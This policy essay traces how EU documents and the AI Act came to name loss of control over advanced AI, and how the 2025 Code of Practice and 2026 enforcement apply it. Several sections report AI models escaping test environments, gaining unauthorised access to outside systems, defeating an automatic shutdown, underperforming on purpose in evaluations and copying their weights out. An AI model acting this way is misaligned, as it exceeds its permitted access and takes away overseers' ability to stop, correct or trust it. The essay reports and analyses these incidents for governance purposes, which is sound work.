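*Defending Compute Thresholds* counted around 20 covered models in early 2025, ten times as many as the Commission had named 14 months before. The total must be higher in 2026, since developers have kept training larger models, but it can only be estimated because many companies do not publish their figures. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission called training computation an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*.

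### Bletchley, Washington and the word "control"

While the negotiators argued about tiers, other governments were making their own commitments on advanced AI. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU later chose. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers on the same day. On 1 and 2 November Ursula von der Leyen attended the British government's summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration.

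All three added to the pressure for a deal. Benifei cited them as reasons to finish the AI Act, telling the IAPP that Parliament wanted to "put our chip on the table". The idea of measuring computing power had reached Brussels before the American order, since Google was arguing against it there earlier in October. The order probably made the idea easier to defend, because European companies could no longer describe it as a purely European burden.

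The leaked draft of 6 December includes a recital listing risks that "international approaches" had identified, among them "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. The recital's reference to models that copy themselves or train other models closely follows the G7 code. France, Germany and Italy had accepted both documents a few weeks before they opposed binding rules for models, so they could hardly object to the language.

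Biden's order had already used more direct wording, listing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangers of powerful models. This describes active loss of control and gives testers something to look for. The phrase "unintended issues of control" could refer to anything from a rogue superhuman system to a chatbot that ignores its instructions.

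No public evidence shows a negotiator arguing for the new rules because people might lose control of AI. In November 2023 Tudorache spoke of avoiding both too much regulation and too little, and Benifei spoke of protecting fundamental rights. Chun and colleagues draw on the 2024 podcast only for points about the threshold and the balance between product safety and rights. Kutterer thinks "vigorous discussions about existential risks" probably helped shape the category of systemic risk, along with the shortage of time and the example of the Digital Services Act. This is plausible, but it is an outside analyst's inference.

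The draft nevertheless included the warning about control, in a recital on systemic risk. The drafters marked a recital on copyright as "proposed by EP" (the European Parliament), but did not say who had proposed the one on systemic risk.

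## What the final Act says about control, and how it is applied

The warning about control in the leaked draft of December 2023 became part of recital 110 of the final law, Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It can take legal effect through Article 55, which sets out what developers of the most capable general-purpose models must do about systemic risk. Experts appointed by the Commission turned those duties into a detailed code in 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. By then, AI models had begun to break out of their developers' test environments, and lawyers were arguing about whether the Act covers unreleased models.

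### Two definitions and four duties

The Act contains no statement that AI may surpass humans. Recital 1 of the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, still gives the law's purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market". But Article 3(1) describes an AI system as one with "explicit or implicit objectives", wording that Parliament proposed in place of the Commission's "human-defined objectives". The law can therefore apply to a system that has developed its own goals.

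Article 3(64) comes closest to addressing superhuman AI. Like the leaked draft, it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Because the standard rises with the technology, a superhuman model would meet it as soon as it appeared, without anyone having to agree on what "superhuman" means. In practice, regulators start from the amount of computing power used in training.

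Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or the harm they could foreseeably do. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the products that other companies build on it. This requirement fits a biased language model whose errors turn up in hundreds of hiring tools better than it fits loss of control. A model that copied itself to outside servers would spread across the internet without any customer having bought a product, so a developer's lawyer could argue that this danger, however serious, is not a systemic risk under the Act.

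Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, which include attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
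- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of the four mentions control. The requirement that models be corrigible was gone from the text by December 2023, and Article 14, on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. A developer therefore has to address the danger of losing control of a model only if that danger counts as a systemic risk.

### The wording of recital 110

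*Recital 110* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, first lists broad kinds of harm, such as major accidents and damage to democratic processes. It then names dangers to which "international approaches" have drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

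Neither phrase is in the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Council's general approach or Parliament's position of June 2023. The drafters took them from the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code of conduct, so they must have added them in the last five weeks or so before the final trilogue. They also took most of the rest of the list from the G7 code, apparently in a hurry. The official text is still missing a word in "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

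Recital 110 copies part of the Bletchley Declaration but leaves out its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The worst outcome the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", whereas Mady Delvaux's 2016 draft had mentioned the survival of the species.

Recital 110 also attributes the concern to other people, as the expert group's footnote did in 2019, but it mentions no doubters and does not place the danger in the distant future. It lists models copying themselves or training other models as risks, without explaining why. The expert group's 2018 draft had described how an AI that builds its own successor might lose its makers' values, and Nathalie Nevejans had advised Parliament in 2016 to control research on self-replicating robots.

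A recital cannot create a duty, but it can help a court interpret one, as recital 71 of the GDPR did in the Austrian credit case. The duty here is Article 55's general requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a developer claimed that loss of control was too speculative to count, or could not spread "across the value chain", the Commission could reply that the legislators had listed it as an example. That would probably be enough to establish that the developer had to consider the danger.

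The recital does not specify which tests are adequate, how often a model may resist correction before its developer must act, or how much risk is acceptable. A developer could run one brief test and claim to have paid attention.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act left the answers to a code of practice, which the AI Office must encourage under Article 56. The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement of 2023, and Marietje Schaake, who had tried to delete Delvaux's recital in 2016.

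The chapter lists recital 110 as legal text alongside the definition of systemic risk, and uses it to justify four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code uses "loss of control" to mean the risk that people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

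The code's wording is much more direct than the Act's "unintended issues of control". A signatory has accepted that loss of control is a systemic risk, so it cannot easily dispute this with the Commission later. The Commission's press release announcing the code, as quoted by ASIS International, a security professionals' association, similarly mentions "risks related to loss of control over the model".

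The definition comes with a list of possible causes, including deception, power-seeking, self-replication and "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Under the code, developers are also to consider a model's ability to evade human oversight and any "harmful resistance to goal modification", which is Parliament's idea of corrigibility in different words.

Some researchers find the term "loss of control" too vague to act on. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, points out that the code, a Californian law and several companies' safety policies all use the term, but that policymakers lack a shared, practical understanding of it. The code's definition sets no threshold of severity, so it could cover both a model that briefly ignores an instruction to stop and one that escapes permanently. Each company has to decide for itself how to treat the difference.

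### From identifying the risk to reporting it

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's method as a loop that a company repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. The steps for loss of control are as follows.

| Stage | What a signatory must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Adopt a written policy for managing risk and give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Where each level of risk begins |
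| Identification | Include loss of control, and describe how it might happen | The number of scenarios and their detail |
| Analysis | Test the model's abilities and tendencies, and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Which tests to run, if they are state of the art |
| Decision | Continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
| Safeguards | Reduce the risk and secure the model, including against the model itself | Most of the methods |
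| Report | Give the AI Office a detailed account by the time of release, and keep it up to date | How to justify the decision |

Under the code, the framework has to include a forecast of when the company expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions. In 2016 and 2017, members of Parliament had instead dealt with uncertainty about the timing of superhuman AI by removing the date from their text.

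Suppose a developer measures part of the risk by asking a model to switch off the monitoring software in a simulated computer network. The developer's framework might assign level one to models that never succeed, level two to those that sometimes succeed, and level three to those that succeed reliably and unnoticed. A new model that succeeds in 3 out of 100 attempts would be at level two, but the code requires a safety margin because a test can miss an ability and a model may have performed badly on purpose. The developer might therefore treat the model as close to level three, restrict its access to tools, add a second monitoring system and test it again.

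Because a model might deliberately underperform in tests, the code of practice requires developers to use methods that reduce the chance of it deceiving its testers. Developers must also give testers a version with as few safeguards as possible, and should normally allow at least 20 business days for an evaluation. Independent outsiders must evaluate the model as well, a requirement that Parliament had dropped from its own position in June 2023. A company can do without outsiders only if it has searched and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. Any model released before the code's publication can serve as that earlier model, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

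The security rules treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, like a disgruntled employee. Developers must run models, including unreleased ones, in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. This is meant to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, to somewhere outside the company's control.

After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights law. A model copying its own weights out of the company counts as a cybersecurity breach. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident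 is resolved. The Commission has since published a reporting form, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Most of this is stricter and more specific than anything in the earlier drafts. The obvious weakness is the decision stage, because neither the Act nor the code sets a limit on acceptable risk. In the example above, the developer could also have declared a 3% success rate acceptable and released the model unchanged. It would have had to justify this to the AI Office, which could disagree.

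### Signatories and the Commission's powers

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and several smaller companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it too accepted loss of control as a named risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

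Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it can choose another way to show that it does. It can also still argue that loss of control falls outside the definition of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues describe adherence to the code as less than conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing does not guarantee it. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

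The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it became able to request information, access models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

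The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, but not these powers. In its proposal, the Commission had asked to supervise more of the products that companies build on their own models, but had not proposed changing Article 55. The supplier of the supermarket's hiring software therefore has until December 2027 to meet the main requirements for its tool, while the company that made the underlying model is already subject to inspection.

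### The first requests for information

The Commission soon had a reason to use its powers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under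 human direction, oversight and control". Her statement is close to Parliament's 2017 demand and goes well beyond Article 55, which requires developers only to assess and reduce risks.

Even a request for information, the mildest of the new powers, may be open to challenge. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, as it did. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it was required even in this case.

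Part of the difficulty is how Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover breaking into a company's computers, unless a court treats damage to data as harm to property. The code does include cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

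In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a breach of the rules, but notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have reported one incident unnecessarily and failed to report another that it should have.

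### A research model that reached the internet

An event later that month is a better test of whether the Act covers unreleased models. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an automatic shutdown also failed. This was arguably a brief loss of control under the code's definition, because people could not reliably stop the model. It would not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control.

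Several provisions suggest that the Act did not apply:

- **The research exclusion.** Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.
- **The definition of a model.** Under Article 3(63), a model used for research, development or prototyping before its release is not a "general-purpose AI model" at all.
- **The definition of a provider.** Article 3(3) describes a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Read literally, this means that a company that never releases a model is not its provider and has no duties under Article 55.

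The exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions probably does not cover a model that gets online against its developer's wishes. The internet is part of the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

Recital 97 exempts ordinary general-purpose models if a company's use of them is "purely internal", is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission could therefore argue that Article 55 covers a highly capable model once a company uses it internally, for example to help train the next one, even if nobody outside can buy it. That argument would not easily extend to OpenAI's research model, because the recital also excludes models used only for research, development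 or prototyping before release.

Other provisions also support the view that the Act covers models before release. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use, and the word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Under Article 52, the two-week period for notifying the Commission about a model can begin before its training does. Recital 114 calls for measures along a model's entire lifecycle, and recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development.

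The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if the duties begin when a company releases a model but then cover the model's whole history, including later changes. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. On that view, Article 55 could apply to OpenAI's research model if OpenAI made it by further training a model already on sale. If it came from a new training run from which OpenAI had released nothing, the exclusions would probably exempt it, even if it was more capable and more dangerous. OpenAI's description of it as a research model fits either case.

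The code appears to go further. Signatories must take account of models still in development in their frameworks and run quick tests at set points during training. They have also promised to continue "the development" of a model only if its risks are acceptable. For a model intended for release, some duties can start well before release. A developer that learned on 1 March that a new model would cross the threshold would have to notify the Commission by 15 March and have a framework in place by 12 April, even if it planned to release the model in November.

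But under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict, and "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. If an unreleased research model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, it is not clearly a "model" under the code. A signatory could make this argument to avoid the promise about development, although the code also provides for an interpretation that serves its purpose.

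Even if both the Act and the code applied, OpenAI might not have had to file an incident report. If the model reached the internet without causing serious harm, the code would treat the event as a "near miss". A near miss can require a company to review its framework and update its report on a released model that is the same as, or similar to, the one involved. The code sets no separate deadline for near misses, so the AI Office might not hear about one until weeks or months later.

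The Commission's powers also apply mainly to models on the market. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not expressly let it stop a training run, and a recall would have no effect on an unreleased model.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after an earlier pause, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the AI Act, depends on legal computing thresholds, and the company has a separate policy for practices that go beyond the law. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier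 reinforcement learning run continues. The AI Act contains no such requirement, and OpenAI did not need the Commission's approval to resume training three days later.

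## Why the wording changed

The table gives the answers to the four questions for ten texts, from Delvaux's draft to the final Act.

| Text | May AI surpass humans? | May people lose control? | How bad would that be? | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft, 2016 | Yes, within a few decades | Yes | Could threaten the survival of the species | No |
| Robotics resolution, 2017 | Yes, in the long term | Not stated | Not stated | No |
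| Expert group's draft, 2018 | Implied: AGI might build more powerful successors | Implied: AI might "lose alignment with human values" | "Very high" harm in some cases | No |
| Final ethics guidelines, 2019 | Only in a footnote that mentions superintelligence | Not stated | High impact | No |
| Parliament's ethics resolution, 2020 | Not stated | Implied: people must be able to regain control | Breaches of ethical principles | No, but Parliament asked for a law |
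| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | If adopted: human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Resolution on AI in a digital age, 2022 | Yes, in many areas, but as a hypothetical | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Council's general approach, 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | If adopted: the same, with rules for general-purpose AI to follow |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Not stated | Partly: risks from "delegating control" | Harm to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | If adopted: developers assess risks and make models corrigible |
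| AI Act, 2024 | Not stated | Yes: "unintended issues of control" | Could affect an entire city or community | Yes: developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks |

Superhuman AI appears only in non-binding texts. Drafters removed references to loss of control in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and the Commission left them out of its 2021 proposal, but negotiators put them back in 2023.

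None of the six explanations below accounts for all the changes. The best-supported explanation is expert disbelief for 2019, the design of product safety law for 2021, and the release of ChatGPT for 2023. Nobody involved in the 2017 cut gave a public reason for it.

Scholars have covered only part of the period. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 documents from international bodies, eight of them from the EU, and knew of no earlier systematic study of such texts from 2018 to 2025. They studied what counts as success in the documents rather than why drafters changed the wording, and their collection starts after the robotics resolution. The best evidence for why a text changed is a reason that a participant gave at the time. Most of the available evidence is weaker and shows only that the text changed soon after someone asked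 for the change, or that the new wording matched theirs.

### Industry lobbying

Companies gain much more from weakening a duty than from deleting a warning that requires no action. If lobbying drove the changes, we would expect lawmakers to have weakened duties after companies complained about them, but they could have left the warnings in place.

The Council's 2022 drafts fit this fairly well. In May of that year, France proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory (Schyns 2023), quotes a paper that Google gave the Commission in July. Google wrote that some of the Act's requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. In September the Czech presidency postponed the duties. Microsoft told the presidency that autumn that the law needed no specific section on general-purpose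 AI.

But the governments may have had reasons of their own. Schyns obtained minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May at which some of them already wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law. Even this does not settle who influenced whom, because a Google vice-president had argued against the duties in April at a Politico conference that Google sponsored. Brando Benifei and Axel Voss also took part in the conference.

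Lobbyists then turned to Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations and one in ten was with civil society. From 2019 to 2022, the share with companies and trade associations was 56%. Members registered the most meetings, 67, in March, when Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later dropped that idea in favour of lighter duties on foundation models.

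The Observatory attributes this retreat to lobbying, but its evidence is the timing. Voss had objected publicly that the proposal would cover many harmless activities, and other members could have agreed with him without prompting from Google. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, gave the Observatory one of the few first-hand accounts of what companies asked for. She said that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT and wanted "flexibility", and that Microsoft preferred voluntary commitments to mandatory ones. In her account, neither company raised superhuman AI.

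The result matched the requests more closely on outside checks. During the final negotiations, Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models. The US government suggested that these experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act does not require an outside auditor, but Parliament had already partly conceded this point in June by making independent experts optional.

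Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) claims that the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to rules on foundation models was "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". It cites visits by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and industry's dominant share of meetings with senior Commission officials. This is good evidence of access but not of what changed the three governments' minds, since they also had domestic companies to protect.

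Lobbying is an even weaker explanation for the missing warnings. None of these studies identifies a company that asked Parliament to cut Delvaux's sentence, and the direct evidence that industry pressured the expert group concerns red lines. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk helped large companies in 2023 by getting them meetings with politicians and distracting attention from present harms. If so, those companies had a reason to keep the warnings.

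Later pressure did not remove loss of control from the rules either. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the Observatory's finding that large companies pressed the Commission to weaken the code, and that the US mission to the EU also objected to it. The final code may be milder as a result, but it still requires signatories to assess loss of control. *EU* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, argued that technology companies had shaped the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus did not change the duties on the most capable models.

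### Expert disbelief and the fear of science fiction

The evidence that disbelief changed the wording is more direct, because people gave it as their reason at the time. Some members of the expert group doubted that anyone could build AGI, and Voss wrote in 2021 that there were "significant doubts" about superintelligence.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, submitted *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to the consultation on the expert group's draft. It called the long-term concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and asked the group to exclude them. It quoted Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, as someone was to accidentally build the space station out of Lego. If the group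 kept the risks, the think tank wanted an equal section on the long-term benefits of unforeseeable advances.

The group moved some way in this direction, shortening the passage and putting the disputed examples in a footnote. But the think tank's submission was one of more than 500, and there is no evidence that it changed anyone's vote. Disbelief was also not the think tank's only motive. It promotes the use of AI, thought the whole draft too negative and wanted the group to drop transparency as a requirement. Arguing that a danger is imaginary helps an organisation that opposes strict rules, even if it sincerely believes the argument.

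In the same submission, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, dismissed AI that builds better AI as science fiction but mentioned a modest version of it as a commercial goal. It objected to the draft's definition of AI as something "designed by humans" because many companies wanted machine learning systems that could build other such systems. Its example was Google's AutoML, which automates part of a developer's work and is far from an AGI that redesigns itself.

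The robotics debate also provides some evidence of disbelief. Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, reported that sources in Brussels considered Delvaux's draft "far-fetched" and thought it dealt with very theoretical issues. The sources were anonymous and were judging the whole draft, which also proposed an EU agency for robotics and rules on liability.

The main problem with doubt as an explanation is that it does not match what Parliament cut. Members who doubted that AI would surpass humans should have wanted to delete that claim first. Marietje Schaake's proposal to remove the entire recital fits this, but in both 2017 and 2022 Parliament kept the mention of superhuman AI and removed the mention of a threat to human control. Later laws left out superhuman AI too, but by then AI was improving quickly and doubts should have been weakening.

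Fear of ridicule fits 2017 a little better, since a sentence about the end of the species sounds more like something from a film than a sentence about intelligence does. But a committee that feared ridicule would have cut robot personhood first. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) criticizes most reports of the committee's vote for putting personhood in their headlines, and the full Parliament kept the idea anyway.

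Some members may have wanted the resolution to be about machines that already existed. On the day of the vote, Voss's political group published EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement subtitled "no longer a thing of the future". It presents robots in medicine and car manufacturing as everyday reality and calls for rules on liability, innovation and ethics. But the statement shows how the group chose to promote the resolution, and it does not mention the deleted warning.

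### The "very distant future", eight years later

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines* that the AI HLEG expert group published in December 2018 described all current AI as domain-specific and placed self-improving AGI in "the very distant future". The first statement fairly described most systems then on sale. As of late 2026, a single commercial model can write software, draft contracts, interpret images and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

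The forecast is harder to judge because the group had in mind the specific danger of an AGI that improves itself without supervision. The full scenario has not happened, since people still decide which models to train and what those models are for. But AI companies now use their models for most of their programming and for part of the research behind the next generation. In that sense, part of the "very distant" scenario has arrived in only eight years.

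Delvaux's first estimate, "a few decades", has held up better than the phrase Parliament adopted, "in the long-term", which gives no date to check. A few decades from 2016 would run at least to the late 2030s, and AI developers now commonly expect superhuman AI within that period.

None of this shows why anyone cut the words. Someone in 2018 could honestly have concluded from the systems of the day that AGI was very far off, and turned out to be wrong. Delvaux may have been right partly by luck, since the draft gave no evidence for its date. A member who expected superhuman AI soon might still have voted to delete the warning, either to keep a compromise together or because the warning seemed out of place in a resolution on liability.

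The expert group's case for research did not depend on AGI being near, so opponents who answered only that AGI was far away had not shown that the research was a waste of money.

### The internal market and product safety

The design of EU law best explains the Commission's silence in 2021, and it is one of the few explanations with a recorded reason. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". This makes it less likely that the Commission overlooked general models.

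*The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) places the proposal within the EU's digital single market strategy and its New Legislative Framework, the product safety rules the Commission modelled the Act on. An inspector working under these rules needs a product, a manufacturer and a list of requirements, and a warning that humanity might lose control of its creation includes none of these. This would also explain why superhuman AI appears only in resolutions and guidelines, whose drafters did not have to write anything an inspector could apply.

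The legal basis cannot explain why members removed the warning in 2017, though. Delvaux's original draft, printed with the amendments on Parltrack, had already asked for a directive under Article 114, the treaty provision on the internal market, and the European Parliament's final request used the same article.

The resolution's subject may have mattered more than its legal basis. In recital Y, the European Parliament considered it appropriate "to start with civil liability issues", given how far robotics and AI had developed. Recital X calls for a gradual and pragmatic approach that does not stifle innovation. A member who agreed with both could have thought that human survival should be addressed later. The recitals give these reasons for the resolution's priorities, but no member cited them as reasons for the cut.

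The law's design explains the special committee's text even less well. In 2022 the committee removed the phrase about AI escaping human control, even though it had no legislation to draft. The final AI Act then addressed control in a recital while keeping the internal market as its legal basis. That legal basis affected the form the concern took in 2024, since a developer has to treat loss of control partly as a risk to the EU market.

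Companies also used the law's design as an argument. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (November 2023), a joint statement by technology industry associations, opposed the planned rules on foundation models on the grounds of technological neutrality and a risk-based approach. This makes the two explanations difficult to separate, because an official might reject a rule because it did not fit the legal model, or might repeat that argument because industry had supplied it.

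### Competition from fundamental rights

Many members wanted the EU to deal with discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions before it dealt with hypothetical machines. If these concerns replaced concern about loss of control, later texts should mention rights where earlier texts mentioned control.

In 2022, the special committee's final paragraph dropped the reference to escape from human control and added racial and sex discrimination, an example from the Greens' amendment. The same may have happened in 2017. Recital H of the resolution the European Parliament adopted that year lists almost the same concerns about machine learning that Schaake and two colleagues had raised in their amendment. The wording matches closely in both cases, but only the 2022 amendment put discrimination into the paragraph that discussed escape from control. In 2017, the two concerns were in separate recitals,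 so members could have kept both.

By 2023 the two concerns were growing together. Chun and colleagues, citing a 2024 podcast, report that the Act began as a product safety law and that Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda against pressure from the Commission. In the same position, Parliament also asked for models that people could correct.

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes the opposite complaint, that a focus on safety pushed structural harms aside. The article's example is a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons related to gender or race. The software has not malfunctioned or been hacked, so ordinary safety tests might miss the harm. The applicant may not notice it either, unless the system gives reasons for its decision. Deepak P finds little about this kind of transparency in the safety initiatives of late 2023, and fears that discriminatory systems will be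 sold as "safe AI".

Deepak P's argument about the AI Act is based on a comparison of wording. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, "safety" mostly refers to the safety of people or to safety components in products. Parliament's December 2023 press release on the final deal described a law to ensure that AI "is safe". Deepak P concludes that the safety of people had "taken a backseat".

One phrase in a press release is weak evidence for a change in a law, and the same sentence also mentions fundamental rights and democracy. The phrase was not new either, since Wörsdörfer describes the 2021 proposal as already aiming for AI that is "safe to use" and respects fundamental rights. The Act also gained an article on the right to an explanation, which gives the rejected applicant much of the transparency that Deepak P wants. The drafting therefore supports Dan Hendrycks's 2023 reply to similar complaints,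 that societies can deal with present and future harms together.

Later events make Deepak P's concern look stronger. Lawmakers postponed the main rules for hiring tools but not the duties on the most capable models, so someone who loses a job to biased software has to wait longer for protection than someone worried about a rogue model. But the watchdogs that studied the delay blame technology companies, not AI safety campaigners, and Deepak P's article appeared two years before the delay.

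### Advocates of AI safety

Organised advocacy could explain why lawmakers mentioned control again in 2023, but it hardly explains why they cut earlier references. Warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates were already famous by 2016, yet Parliament still removed Delvaux's sentence. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute proposed detailed rules for general-purpose AI without raising loss of control, so its proposal does not directly explain the 2023 wording.

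The strongest sign that AI safety research influenced the text is the word "corrigibility" in Parliament's 2023 position. A drafter of product law would be unlikely to think of that word alone, so someone who knew the research probably suggested it or wrote something the negotiators read.

Safety researchers and campaigners also had a less direct route to influencing the Act, through other governments. They helped make loss of control a subject for diplomats, whose Bletchley Declaration supplied the Act's phrase about control. The EU drafts cannot show how much the campaigners contributed to the declaration.

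Advocates' influence is easiest to see in the 2025 Code of Practice. The Commission gave some of them the job of writing it, so their role does not have to be inferred from similar wording. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs of its safety chapter, which gave advocates authority over the draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory's lobbying figures put all civil society groups in one category, so they do not separate organisations that worry about extinction from those that campaign against facial recognition. Google alone had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their staff in 2023, while all civil society groups together had twelve. Safety groups therefore had far fewer meetings than industry, but a small group can still influence the wording if it supplies a paragraph when negotiators need one.

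### The shock of ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT fits the timing of the 2023 changes better than any other cause. In April 2023, members negotiating the Act wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement, had made them reconsider their work. Chun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's release caught policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which puts more emphasis on lobbying, agrees that ChatGPT intensified the debate.

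The Council had already spent a year drafting rules on general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released, but the debate became more urgent afterwards. Ministers had been content to leave the details for later, while Parliament wanted binding duties at once. The 2021 approach also became harder to defend, because millions of people had tried the chatbot and anyone could see that one model had many uses.

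The members' stated reason explains why they decided to regulate powerful models, but not necessarily why they mentioned loss of control. ChatGPT's popularity could have led only to rules on copyright, false information and school essays. The negotiators borrowed the phrase about control later, when they were short of time and needed wording that many governments had already accepted. That would also explain why they adopted a phrase about control but not a claim that AI might surpass humans, since they used the wording that was available and did not have to reopen the argument about superintelligence.

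## What this implies for laws on frontier AI

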